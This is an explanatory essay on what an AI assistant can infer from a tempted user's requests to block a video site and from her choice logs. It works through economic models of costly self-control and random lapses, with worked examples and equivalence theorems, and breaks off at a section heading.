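# What AI assistants can infer from tempted users' choices, and what follows for removing or offering options

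## Temptation, menus and what an assistant observes

Ruth plans to spend the afternoon writing a report, so at noon she asks her AI assistant to hide a video site until six. The site is free and she could ignore it, but she would rather not have the option. Economists call this a demand for commitment, meaning a preference for a smaller set of options over a larger set that contains it. They have studied it since 1955, when Robert Strotz described people who foresee that their later choices will go against their present plans and therefore want to restrict those choices in advance.

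An assistant trying to learn what Ruth wants can sensibly interpret her request in two ways. She may expect to stay off the site all afternoon and find that tiring, or she may expect to give in some of the time.

Software can already act on requests like hers. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, can control a user's own PC, and users can write rules for which actions need their approval, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Google's *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*, from December 2026, describes a parent typing a request to lock a child's phone for dinner, which takes effect at once. Unlike that parent, Ruth wants to restrict herself.

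People also commonly want protection from video. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people looked back over their day and reported which temptations they had tried to resist. They failed about 30% of the time with smoking and with alcohol, 35% with shopping, and 76% with media such as television and social networks. Based on that figure alone, Ruth probably expects to give in. But the figure doesn't measure how much effort it took to resist successfully, and she may not resemble the average.

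### Menus, and why anyone would want a shorter one

In this literature, a menu is the set of options a person will later choose from. The usual set-up has two dates, so Ruth picks a menu at noon and chooses from it during the afternoon. In *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) trace this set-up to the economist David Kreps. Ruth's menu holds the report and the videos unless the assistant hides the site, which leaves only the report.

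Someone who feels no temptation never gains from a shorter menu. Dean (2017) gives the argument in *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture slides. Such a standard chooser cares only about the best option on the menu. If an added option is better than everything already there, they will take it and end up better off. If it isn't, they will ignore it and be as well off as before.

A larger menu can help even when the person doesn't yet know which option they will want. Dean's example is a choice, months ahead, between a menu with cocoa, a menu with lemonade and a menu with both. Most people would choose the menu with both, because they don't know what the weather will be. This is a preference for flexibility, and Ruth may have some of it too if her report might need a tutorial from the video site.

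Explaining the opposite wish, for fewer options, requires temptation. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) opens with the example of a person who thinks about lunch in the morning, before feeling hungry, and prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger. By lunchtime, the person will crave the hamburger. The person therefore picks a vegetarian restaurant, which a standard chooser would have no reason to do.

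The morning choice of menu matters because very different people can make the same choice at lunch. Lipman and Pesendorfer imagine someone who struggles to control calories but orders the same meal as a person who simply enjoys rich food. Only the choice of menu distinguishes the two. Similarly, a log of Ruth's afternoons might contain only videos, whether she loves them or regrets them.

Some people commit themselves when offered the chance, though fewer than one might guess. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari in which subjects chose between $100 and a later $110. About 65% reversed themselves, preferring the $110 when both payments were far off and the $100 when it was near. Casari then let those subjects lock in the later payment in advance. When this was free, 61.5% did so, but only 17.9% did when it cost $2. Paying $2 is better evidence of a real wish to commit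 than taking the free offer, which someone who doesn't care either way might accept.

Lipman and Pesendorfer also report a field experiment in which Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered people a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount that the customer had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, and 28.8% accepted. Choosing this account seems to mean more than choosing a free lock in a laboratory, because giving up access to one's own money is itself a sacrifice.

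### Two explanations of one request

Economists describe Ruth's situation with two quantities. Commitment utility, u, is how good she judges an option to be in advance, if it will be the only one available. Temptation utility, v, is how strongly the option pulls at the moment of choice. In Dean's slides, a salad has a u of 4 and a v of 0, while a burger has a u of 1 and a v of 4. Ruth's report is like the salad, with the higher u, and the videos are like the burger, with the higher v. If u and v ranked the options in the same order, she would have no reason to hide any of them from herself.

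That much is common ground. The explanations part over what she expects to happen at three o'clock with the site one click away.

On the willpower-cost reading, she expects to keep writing, but resisting the most tempting option on the menu involves a loss, called the self-control cost. The loss grows with the gap in v between that option and the one she chooses. If the assistant hides the site, she writes the same report without that loss. Gul and Pesendorfer built the standard model of this. In their lunch example, a person who resists the hamburger is better off than if the restaurant served only hamburgers, but worse off than if it served none.

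On the lapse reading, Ruth doesn't resist temptation, so she spends no effort on self-control. She does whatever appeals to her most at the time, and at noon she can't tell how tempting the site will be. Some afternoons the temptation is weak and she writes, but she wants the site gone because on other afternoons she watches videos until five. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, study this as the random Strotz model, named after the economist who started the subject.

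The two kinds of model overlap somewhat. In the random Strotz model, a person wants commitment only because they fear giving in. A person with self-control costs may want it to avoid the effort of resisting, but may also fear giving in, since some temptations will be too strong to be worth resisting. Dekel and Lipman prove that models of the two kinds can fit exactly the same choices of menu but differ about what the person later picks from it.

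Even so, the readings differ on what a good afternoon was like for Ruth. Suppose the assistant leaves the site available and she writes until six anyway. If she is someone who sometimes lapses, the temptation happened to be weak and she lost nothing. If resisting takes willpower, she spent six hours exerting it. The log of what she did is the same in both cases.

### Sophisticated and naive users

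This all assumes that Ruth knows herself fairly well at noon. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, examine what happens when people don't. Their example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February virtually everyone would pick the seven hours, but on the morning of April 1 most people would put the work off.

A sophisticated person correctly predicts their own later choices, while a naive person doesn't foresee that they will give in. A naive user asked at noon will sincerely say that they'll spend the whole afternoon on the report. Other people know they have a weakness but underestimate it. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. The existence of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs suggests that people have some foresight. But some people repeatedly fail to quit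 smoking and predict each time that they will have the willpower tomorrow, which suggests naivety.

O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only sophisticated people would want to commit themselves to smaller choice sets, because naive people see no danger. Ruth's request is therefore some evidence that she foresees a problem, but an assistant shouldn't take the lack of such a request from another user as evidence that the site does that user no harm.

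Both terms concern predictions about choices. Someone who always resists temptation has no lapse to predict, but can still misjudge how tired resisting will make them.

### Running a model of choice backwards

A preference learner infers what a person wants from what the person does or says. It uses a model of how wants produce choices to work out which wants would have produced the choices it observes. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, that would account for the person's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it.

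The method works on large datasets. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic and distance against factors such as hills and scenery. The project had to assume that people more or less take the routes they want, which seems harmless enough for driving.

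*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes people choose what they want, apart from random error, will conclude that this person values smoking. It may also predict the person's smoking very well, so its accuracy won't reveal the mistake. If the learner's model includes temptation, the same behavior is compatible with wanting to quit.

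More data of the same kind may not settle the question. Rawat and Rust stress that several reward functions can account for the same behaviour, a problem that economists and computer scientists share. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the stronger result that any reward function is compatible with what a person does if the learner assumes nothing about how the person gets from wants to actions. Favouring simple explanations doesn't help either, because for every sensible account of a person there is another, about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way.

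That result is easy to dismiss, since nobody believes that Ruth is trying to fail. But common sense doesn't rule out either the effort of using willpower or lapses as an explanation, because both are ordinary human experiences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds a similar obstacle for a class of agents that includes people whose plans change as a reward gets close. Their behaviour alone generally doesn't determine the reward well enough to work out which choices would be best for them. The learner has to add its own assumptions, and its conclusions about Ruth will depend on them.

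### What the assistant has to go on

An assistant on Ruth's laptop could collect at least five kinds of evidence.

- **A choice log** is a record of what she chose from the options shown, without any record of which menus she wanted. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant that reads screenshots, application titles and web addresses. It also asks users what they intend to do, because the same video site can be a lecture for one person and a diversion for another.
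- **Requests to block** are choices between menus, like the one Ruth made at noon.
- **Ratings** come afterwards, when she judges how the afternoon went. Choi and colleagues collected ratings of how well people's activity had matched their intentions.
- **Stated predictions** are her answers to a question such as "how long will you spend on the site if I leave it alone?" They differ from intentions. Ruth can intend to write all afternoon and predict that she won't.
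- **Hesitation** is the time she takes to decide. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times are essentially free to collect, and that slower decisions tend to go with weaker preferences. With temptation about, a long pause might also be a struggle.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) combines such different kinds of evidence by treating each piece as a choice from a set of alternatives. For instance, a person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. Identifying the right set matters a good deal in Ruth's case. When she asked for the block, she was choosing between two menus, one with the videos and one without. A learner that treats her request as just another choice of the report over the videos loses the evidence about temptation.

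### Removing, restricting and offering

Removing an option means taking it off the menu, so the site will not load before six no matter what Ruth does. Lukoff and colleagues mention Freedom, a desktop program that blocks websites and has no override.

Restricting an option means keeping it on the menu but making it less convenient. The assistant might cap Ruth at twenty minutes, make her wait before the page loads, charge her money, or require some effort from her. A research tool called LocknType made people type a random string of digits before a distracting app would open. Some restrictions are so light that they hardly count, such as the limits in Apple's Screen Time, which users can choose to ignore.

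Offering an option means adding one, either a substitute, such as a short walk or a single video at four o'clock, or a lock that Ruth can use or leave alone. Lukoff and colleagues' app SwitchTube comes close to such a lock. It lets people switch whenever they like between a home page full of recommendations and one that starts with a search box.

The assistant's inference also depends on whether it treats a whole site as one option or considers its features separately. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 YouTube users and found that about half were trying to change how they used it, or planned to within a month. About half of the goals concerned watching different things, and only about a third concerned watching less. Choi and colleagues interviewed one person who had to disable a blocking program to study English on YouTube, and then got distracted. Ruth may be tempted by the recommendations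 on the home page, but she might be glad to keep the rest of the site on her menu all afternoon.

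## Why willpower costs and random lapses produce the same requests

Ruth's request to hide the video site ranks only two menus. Dekel and Lipman's result covers every ranking of menus she could express, including how much she would give up to get one menu rather than another. Following it takes some arithmetic, so suppose her options have these utilities:

| Option | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
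| Report | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Videos | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The scale is arbitrary, but the differences between scores matter. At noon, she judges an afternoon of videos to be 6 points worse than an afternoon of writing.

### What a menu is worth if resisting is costly

In the Gul-Pesendorfer model, the value of a menu is

**max(u + v) − max v**

where each maximum runs over the options on the menu. The option with the highest u + v is the one she will choose, and the option with the highest v is the one that tempts her most. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, rearrange the formula so that its meaning is easier to see. A menu is worth the u of the chosen option, minus a self-control cost equal to the v of the most tempting option less the v of the chosen one.

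With the site available, Ruth chooses the report because 10 is greater than 7. Her willpower cost of resisting the videos is 3 − 0 = 3, so the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. If the assistant hides the site, she has nothing to resist, so the menu is worth 10. A menu with only the videos would be worth 4.

If the videos had a v of 7, their u + v would be 11, and Ruth would give in. Her self-control cost would then be zero, and the menu would be worth 4, the same as having only the videos. But she would know at noon that she was going to give in.

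The number 7 has a concrete meaning because Gul and Pesendorfer allow options to be lotteries. If a fair coin locked Ruth into the report on heads and into the videos on tails, the toss would be worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 on average, so she would be indifferent between tossing the coin and leaving the site available. In principle, someone could measure the value of a menu by offering her enough gambles of this kind.

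Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits the formula if and only if it meets four conditions. Three resemble standard conditions in the theory of choice under risk: the person can compare any two menus without contradicting themselves, their ranking is continuous, and mixing two menus with the same third menu doesn't reverse how the person ranks those two.

The fourth condition, set betweenness, is about temptation. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the menu that combines them must rank between the two or level with one of them. Ruth's values of 10, 7 and 4 fit this pattern. For someone who feels no temptation, the combined menu would always be exactly as good as A.

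The condition follows from two assumptions: an option she doesn't choose can never make her better off, and only the most tempting option on a menu does any harm. Suppose she would choose something from A, while the most tempting option comes from B. Then A alone is at least as good as the combined menu, because she can make the same choice with no more temptation. B alone is no better than the combined menu, because she would face the same temptation with fewer options. If her choice and the strongest temptation come from the same menu, the combined menu is exactly as good as that menu.

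Set betweenness is a stronger assumption than it looks. Dekel and colleagues describe a dieter who would like a menu with only broccoli. Adding chocolate cake or potato chips makes the menu worse, and adding both makes it worse than adding either one. Set betweenness rules this out, because the menu with both snacks combines the two menus with one snack each and so can't be worse than both. But the dieter's ranking makes sense if they don't know whether they will crave something sweet or salty.

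To allow for such people, economists average the Gul-Pesendorfer formula over several possible versions of v, weighted by their probabilities. In this random Gul-Pesendorfer model, a person may use willpower to resist on some days and give in on others. In Dekel and colleagues' numerical example, the menu is worth 3 with broccoli alone, 1.5 with either snack added and 0 with both.

### What a menu is worth if the later self indulges

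In Strotz's model, the later self takes the option with the highest v, breaking ties in favor of the highest u. The person choosing a menu in advance foresees this, so the menu is worth the u of the option the later self will take. Ruth's menu is therefore worth 4, and leaving the report on it does her no good.

In this model, a tiny change in temptation can make a menu's value jump. Suppose the v of the videos fell to 0.01. The later self would still choose them over the report, whose v is 0, and the menu would still be worth 4. If the v of the videos then fell to 0, the later self would break the tie in favor of the report, and the menu's value would jump to 10. In the Gul-Pesendorfer model, that last step would raise the value only from 9.99 to 10. Dekel and Lipman consider the jump implausible as well as inconvenient, and point out that a different rule for ties wouldn't remove it.

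In the random Strotz model, uncertainty can remove this jump in the menu's value. A menu is worth the average u of what Ruth's possible later selves would choose, weighted by their probabilities. If she expects to write with probability p, the menu with both options is worth 10p + 4(1 − p). When the strength of temptation varies smoothly, making the videos slightly less tempting makes a lapse slightly less likely, so the menu's value rises gradually.

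Since nobody in this model pays a cost of resisting, it would be natural to expect a different pattern of requests.

### Turning a willpower cost into a chance of lapsing

Dekel and Lipman prove (Theorem 1) that any ranking of menus that fits a random Gul-Pesendorfer model also fits a random Strotz model. They construct the second model from the first.

We start with a single v, as in Ruth's case. Her later self chooses the option with the highest v + A·u, where A is a number between 0 and 1 that she doesn't know at noon. A measures how much the later self cares about her earlier judgement. At A = 0 only temptation counts, and at A = 1 the later self maximises u + v, as in the Gul-Pesendorfer model. We assume A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

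The report now scores 10A and the videos score 3 + 4A, which are equal when A is ½. Ruth writes when A is above ½ and watches videos when it is below. She therefore expects to write half the time, and the menu is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. The menu had the same value under the willpower-cost reading, although there she wrote every time.

The match doesn't depend on these numbers or on there being two options. The general argument has four steps:

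1. Let S(A) be the highest score, v + A·u, that any option on the menu reaches for a given A.
2. Raise A very slightly. The score of the chosen option goes up at a rate equal to its u. The later self might also switch to another option, but only where the two options score the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The slope of S at any A is therefore the u of whatever the later self chooses there. Economists call this an envelope argument.
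3. Add up the slopes from A = 0 to A = 1. Since A is uniform, the total is the average u of the later self's choices, which is the random Strotz value of the menu.
4. The slopes also add up to the total rise in S, which is S(1) − S(0). S(1) is max(u + v) and S(0) is max v, so the total is the Gul-Pesendorfer value as well.

For Ruth, S starts at 3. It rises with a slope of 4 until A = ½, where it reaches 5, and then with a slope of 10 until it reaches 10. The total rise is 7.

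Auction theory uses the same reasoning, as Dekel and Lipman (2009) remark in *Costly Self Control vs. Overwhelming Temptation*, slides on an early version of the result. In an auction, A would be how much a bidder values an object, u the bidder's chance of getting it, and v a payment to the bidder. The bidder's best payoff rises with A at a rate equal to the chance of getting the object.

If a short clip with a u of 7 and a v of 2 is added as a third option, the two models predict different choices but still give the menu the same value. On the willpower-cost reading, the clip's u + v is 9, too low to change Ruth's choice of the report. The videos are still the greatest temptation, so the menu is still worth 7. On the lapse reading, the clip scores 2 + 7A, which is the highest score when A is between ⅓ and ⅔. Ruth now spends a third of the time on each of the videos, the clip and the report,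 and the average of 4, 7 and 10 is again 7. She lapses into a long session less often, but she also writes less often, and the two effects cancel.

If Ruth is unsure which v she will have, the same construction works for each possible v, and averaging the results completes the proof.

### How often she would have to lapse

With two options, the construction gives a simple rule. The later self is indifferent between them when A times the gap in u equals the gap in v. The gap in v is the self-control cost, and because A is uniform, the chance that it falls below the point of indifference equals that point. Hence

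**lapse probability = self-control cost ÷ gap in u**

For Ruth this is 3 ÷ 6, or one half. Both numbers are in the same units, so doubling every utility would not change the answer. The rule applies as long as the cost is no larger than the gap in u. If the cost is larger, people always give in under either reading.

Changing only the v of the videos gives the following:

| v of the videos | Willpower-cost reading | Lapse reading | Value of the menu |
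|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always writes, at a cost of 1 | Watches 1 time in 6 | 9 |
| 3 | Always writes, at a cost of 3 | Watches 3 times in 6 | 7 |
| 5 | Always writes, at a cost of 5 | Watches 5 times in 6 | 5 |
| 7 | Always watches | Always watches | 4 |

The two readings differ most in the behaviour they predict when the v of the videos is slightly under 6, just before their predictions come to agree. At that point, a Ruth with costly self-control writes every afternoon and finds it almost unbearable, while a Ruth who lapses at random hardly ever writes, yet both make the same requests.

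The earlier coin toss helps explain the rule. On either reading, leaving the video site available is as good to Ruth as a fair coin toss that locks her into writing or watching videos. On the lapse reading, the afternoon is such a toss. On the willpower-cost reading, she will certainly write, but the strain of resisting the open site makes writing only as good to her as the toss.

The rule also holds when self-control costs aren't proportional to the gap in v. Some economists think that each bit of resistance costs more when the menu is more tempting. Dekel and Lipman show that models of this kind also have a lapse version, in which a more tempting menu shifts A towards zero. For example, if the higher temptation raised Ruth's cost from 3 to 4.5, A would be uniform between 0 and ⅔. She would lapse three quarters of the time, and the menu would be worth 5.5 on both readings. But her tendency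 to lapse would then depend on the menu, so one fixed set of later selves would no longer cover every request.

### Earlier versions of the result

The lapse-probability rule predates Theorem 1. Bénabou and Pycia (2002) derived it in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control* from a contest between two parts of the same person. A short-sighted Doer cares only about v, while a Planner cares about u + v. Each exerts effort, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

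In Ruth's case, the Doer would gain 3 in v from watching videos and the Planner would gain 3 in u + v from writing. Because the stakes are equal, they exert equal effort and each wins half the time. The model can also include outside cues, such as an autoplaying trailer. If the trailer doubled the effectiveness of the Doer's effort, the odds of giving in would rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

The menu's value matches the Gul-Pesendorfer value only because it leaves out what the two sides spend in their contest. Each side spends 0.75, but Bénabou and Pycia state that the person choosing a menu in advance ignores this spending and cares only about what they will end up doing. If Ruth counted it, the menu would be worth 5.5 to her instead of 7. That seems a substantial omission in a story about inner conflict, although it keeps the lapse reading free of effort costs.

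In their model, the chance of lapsing is also recalculated for every menu, and it involves only two options, the one with the highest u + v and the one with the highest v. With the short clip available, Ruth would still split her time between the report and the videos and never watch the clip. In an early version of their work, Chatterjee and Krishna likewise let the tempted self take over with a probability that depends on the menu. Dekel and Lipman object that it is hard in general to interpret how that probability varies.

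In the published version, Chatterjee and Krishna (2009), *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation*, an "alter ego" appears at random, with the same probability for every menu, and makes the choice. That model is easier to understand, but it no longer reproduces everything that the Gul-Pesendorfer model does. Theorem 1 uses a single distribution of later selves, fixed before anyone looks at a menu, and still gives the Gul-Pesendorfer value for every menu. This makes it a more convincing rival explanation than a probability adjusted to fit each request.

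### Which lapses have a willpower-cost twin

Theorem 1 goes from costly self-control to random lapses. Theorem 2 goes in the other direction, which is usually possible. Dekel and Lipman separate the direction of temptation, meaning what the person craves, from its intensity, which A measures. A low A means an intense temptation. A random Strotz model produces the same requests as some random Gul-Pesendorfer model if, for almost every direction, A has a probability density that meets a mild continuity condition. This rules out any single intensity having a positive probability.

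The proof begins with a change of units. If A is uniform between a and b instead of between 0 and 1, the twin is a Gul-Pesendorfer model with v replaced by

**(v + a·u) ÷ (b − a)**

Suppose A is uniform between 0 and 2, so that Ruth's later self tends to be more considerate. She still lapses when A is below ½, but this now happens a quarter of the time, and the menu is worth 8.5. In the twin model v is halved, so resisting subtracts 1.5 and the menu is again worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5.

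For a density with another shape, such as a hill, Dekel and Lipman cut the area under the curve into thin horizontal strips. Each strip is a uniform distribution over one or more intervals, and each interval has an equivalent Gul-Pesendorfer model. Choosing among these models at random, each with probability equal to its share of the area, reproduces the original model.

In Strotz's original model, with its jump from 4 to 10, the temptation is fixed and certain. It has no density, because all the probability is at one intensity. Self-control costs shrink to zero as the gap in v does, so no model built from them can produce a jump. The same problem arises if Ruth lapses on exactly a third of afternoons, however weak the temptation is. The only exceptions are special cases, such as a temptation that ranks the options in exactly the reverse order to u.

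This exception is of limited use for telling the readings apart. Gul and Pesendorfer obtain Strotz's model as the limit of their own when v is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. On any menu with finitely many options, a large enough multiple gives exactly the same value as Strotz's model. Doubling v is enough for the report and the videos, since the self-control cost is then 6 and the menu's value is 4. An assistant will only see a limited number of requests, so some model with very high self-control costs will always fit them. Such a model also predicts that Ruth gives in nearly everywhere Strotz's does, so little difference between the readings remains.

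### One lapse model, infinitely many willpower models

If the assistant knew Ruth's complete ranking of menus and assumed that she never exerts self-control, it could work out exactly how often she expects to choose each option. This is because, by Theorem 3, a ranking of menus fits at most one random Strotz model, apart from changes of scale. For example, if a menu has two options worth 10 and 4, and only her eventual choice matters, a menu value of 7 means she expects to choose each option half the time. Her ranking of larger menus and menus of lotteries determines the rest of the distribution.

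Random Gul-Pesendorfer models don't have this property, because a menu can lose value through effort or lapses. Dekel and Lipman show how to construct any number of these models. The construction divides the uniform range of A into pieces and replaces each piece with its Gul-Pesendorfer twin.

Cutting Ruth's range at ¼ gives two possible moods. With probability ¼, her v is four times as strong as before. Resisting would cost 12, more than the 6 she would gain, so she watches videos. With probability ¾ she is in a milder mood, and she writes at a cost of 2. The menu is worth ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 8, which is 7 once more. Other cuts give other mixtures:

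| How often she watches videos | Cost of resisting otherwise | Average loss from lapses | Average loss from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 time in 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 time in 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 time in 2 (random Strotz) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each menu has the same value in all four rows, including menus with options that aren't in the example. Ruth's requests determine only the total expected loss, 3. Each lapse is a loss of 6, so her probability of lapsing is at most one half and could be anything lower. The lapse-probability rule therefore gives an upper limit if her afternoons involve both willpower costs and random lapses. Many people would probably recognise themselves more readily in one of the middle rows than in either extreme.

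Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if temptation isn't random and a person sometimes but not always wants commitment, the person's ranking of menus determines u and v together, up to a common change of scale. The same requests fit more than one explanation because we allow temptation to vary. If we assume that Ruth's v is the same every afternoon, we can recover a cost of exactly 3, but her requests don't support that assumption over the alternatives. Dekel and Lipman prove in their Theorem 5 that her requests and later choices together can separate costly self-control from pure lapses.

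### What both readings share

Both readings give the same u, because a menu with a single option gives Ruth nothing to resist and no way to lapse. Her choices between gambles over such menus show how much better she judges the report to be.

They may still differ about whose welfare u measures. Gul and Pesendorfer regard Ruth as one person with consistent preferences, who is clearly better off when an unwanted temptation disappears. They argue that in Strotz's model, a change is clearly an improvement only if it benefits both the earlier and the later self. Ruth's later self wanted the videos, so removing them doesn't meet that standard. Dekel and colleagues often describe u as the person's view of what they ought to do, but add that this interpretation isn't a formal part of the model. An assistant that treats u as Ruth's real interest is therefore siding with her judgement at noon, and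 her ranking of menus can't show that it should.

Given that judgement, every menu also has the same value under both readings. Hiding the site is worthwhile as long as the drawbacks for her total less than 3, whether or not she would have watched any videos.

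## What each kind of record can and cannot show

The figure of 3 came from Ruth's complete ranking of menus, including gambles. A real assistant will have only a few requests, some browsing history and perhaps an answer or two, and these support quite different conclusions.

### Requests to block

A single request shows that Ruth expects to be better off without the site. To learn how much she values having it removed, the assistant would need to know what she would give up for that.

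Some requests are better evidence of temptation than others. People sometimes hide a site just to tidy their screen, but they rarely pay to make their own prospects worse. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that someone who foresees a self-control problem may be willing to pay for this, while someone who expects to stick to their plans never is. In the paper's example, a fixed charge for completing a task can appeal to someone who would otherwise be tempted to settle for a quick payoff. Ruth might ask the assistant to fine her for each visit. But a fine would make the videos less tempting whether or not she expects to resist them, so her request wouldn't show which she expects.

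Requests alone predict behaviour only at the extremes. If Ruth is equally happy with the site open or hidden, nothing tempts her and she will write. If leaving the site open is no better for her than having only the videos, then, ties aside, she expects to give in every time on both readings. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) calls this an overwhelming temptation. Ruth's actual value of 7 lies between these extremes, so she might watch videos anywhere from never to half the time.

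Changes in her requests are similarly ambiguous. Suppose the site redesigns its home page. Ruth judges the options as before, but she now wants to commit in every case where she did before and in some new ones. On the lapse reading, Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 4 implies that strong temptations have become more likely. But if resisting may also take effort, she might be lapsing no more than before and finding it harder to resist.

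### Choice logs

A choice log has the opposite weakness. It shows what Ruth does, but not what she thinks of it.

Dekel and Lipman give a short argument in a footnote that a person's commitment utility in the Gul-Pesendorfer model cannot be identified from their choices from menus. Those choices depend only on the sum of commitment utility u and temptation utility v. We can therefore replace u with any other commitment utility and adjust v to keep the sum the same, and every choice from every menu will stay the same too.

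| Option | u | v | Alternative u | Alternative v | Sum in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Videos | 4 | 3 | 10 | −3 | 7 |

With the alternative numbers, Ruth believes she ought to relax but can't resist working. She writes every afternoon, as before, but at noon she would ask the assistant to hide the report. In a third version, v is zero for both options and u is 10 and 7, so she feels no temptation. A longer log wouldn't help to tell these versions apart.

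The same problem arises if Ruth lapses at random and the strength of temptation varies smoothly. A log also generally can't show which of the two readings is correct, because both describe a person who maximises a utility that may vary from one afternoon to the next. An assistant that has only a log needs other evidence to infer u, such as Ruth's choices between gambles that lock her into writing or into watching videos.

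### A log combined with her advance judgement

Suppose the assistant has learned that u is 10 for the report and 4 for the videos. The log now sets a floor on what removing the site is worth. The proof comes from Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 5:

1. An afternoon with the site open is worth the u of whatever Ruth chooses, minus her self-control cost.
2. That cost is the highest v on the menu minus the v of her choice. Since her choice is on the menu, the cost can't be negative.
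3. The afternoon is therefore worth at most the u of her choice.
4. Averaging over many afternoons, leaving the site open is worth at most the average u of her choices.
5. Hiding the site gives her 10, so the gain is at least 10 minus that average. With two options, this is her lapse rate times the gap in u.

If Ruth watches videos half the time, the average is 7, and removing the site is worth at least 3. Removing it is worth exactly 3 on the lapse reading, and more if writing on the other afternoons takes willpower.

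There is also a ceiling. Writing gains her 6 in u, so she will resist only if resisting costs less than that.

| How often she watches videos | Least that removal can be worth | Most that removal can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Just under 6 |
| 1 time in 4 | 1.5 | Just under 6 |
| 1 time in 2 | 3 | Just under 6 |
| Always | 6 | 6 |

A spotless log turns out to be the least informative. Ruth may not care about videos, or she may be barely coping.

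The floor depends on the assumption that every visit is a lapse. If Ruth sometimes opens the site for a tutorial she needs, the assistant will overestimate what removal is worth. The ceiling seems even less secure, because in the Gul-Pesendorfer model nobody struggles and then gives in. Ek and Samahita (2022), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, allow for effort that fails and for the damage that giving in does to a person's self-image. With these effects, an afternoon of videos that Ruth could have avoided might be worth less to her than the 4 she would get if she had no alternative.

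In *Willpower and compromise effect*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019) use the same two kinds of data, a ranking of single options in advance and later choices from menus, to build a different model. In its simpler version, a person has a fixed stock of willpower, w, and using it does not make the person worse off. The person chooses the option with the highest u among those whose v is no more than w below the highest v on the menu.

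Suppose Ruth's w is 2.5 and her menu includes the short clip from earlier, with a u of 7 and a v of 2. Choosing the report would take 3 units of willpower, more than she has, so she settles for the clip, which takes 1. If the assistant hides the long videos, the report takes only 2, and she writes it. But if the assistant sees her watching the clip and hides that instead, she watches the long videos.

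We can infer a good deal about v from these data. If Ruth ranks the report above the clip but picks the clip when only those two are available, the clip must be more tempting. In one example with four options, Masatlioglu and colleagues narrow the 24 possible temptation rankings to two.

But the same data can't show whether resisting takes effort. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that, except when options tie, a person who resists with effort makes the same later choices as a person with no willpower whose temptation equals u + v. If Ruth were the second kind of person, she would feel more like writing than watching videos by three o'clock. Leaving the site open would then do her no harm, and she would have no reason to ask for the block.

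### Requests and choices together

Her requests reflect everything she expects to lose if the site stays open, including both lapses and effort. The log shows only the lapses. We can therefore find the effort by subtraction:

**average self-control cost = value of removal − lapse rate × gap in u**

Ruth's ranking of menus implies that removal is worth 3 to her. If a log showed that she lapses one time in four, lapses would account for 1.5 of that value and effort for the other 1.5. If she watches more than half the time, neither reading fits, and she may have misjudged herself when she ranked the menus at noon.

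This is why Dekel and Lipman can separate the two models. Their Theorem 5 compares two people with the same u and the same later choices, one who lapses at random and one who has self-control costs. The second person wants commitment whenever the first does and, if anything tempts them, in some further cases too. If the two people instead make the same requests, the one with self-control costs behaves better on average, judged by u.

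A short log may be enough to tell the extreme cases apart. If Ruth gives in half the time, independently each afternoon, she has a 1 in 32 chance of writing on five open afternoons in a row. Milder temptations require a longer log. If removal were worth 1 to her instead of 3, under the lapse reading she would give in one time in six, and she would get through five afternoons without a lapse about 40% of the time.

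No log will show that a user puts exactly zero effort into resisting temptation. Dekel and Lipman note that a sequence of models in which self-control takes effort can fit the same requests as a model of pure lapses, in which she makes no such effort, while predicting choices ever closer to those the lapse model predicts.

Combining requests with choices also helps when people want more options. Ruth might want to keep tutorials available because she seldom needs them but the need is great when it arises, or because she often has a slight need for them. Ahn and Sarver prove in *Preference for flexibility and random choice* that, if a person correctly anticipates their own choices, the two kinds of data together determine how likely each need is and how much it matters.

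The table gives the conclusions if Ruth watches videos half the time and foresees that she will, assuming that one of the two readings, or a mixture of them, is right.

| Record | What removing the site is worth | How often she watches if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| One request to block | More than 0 | Unknown |
| Her full ranking of menus | 3 | Between never and half the time |
| A log | Unknown, possibly less than 0 | Half the time |
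| The log and her u | Between 3 and just under 6 | Half the time |
| Her full ranking and the log | 3, all from lapses | Half the time |

### Predictions, ratings and hesitation

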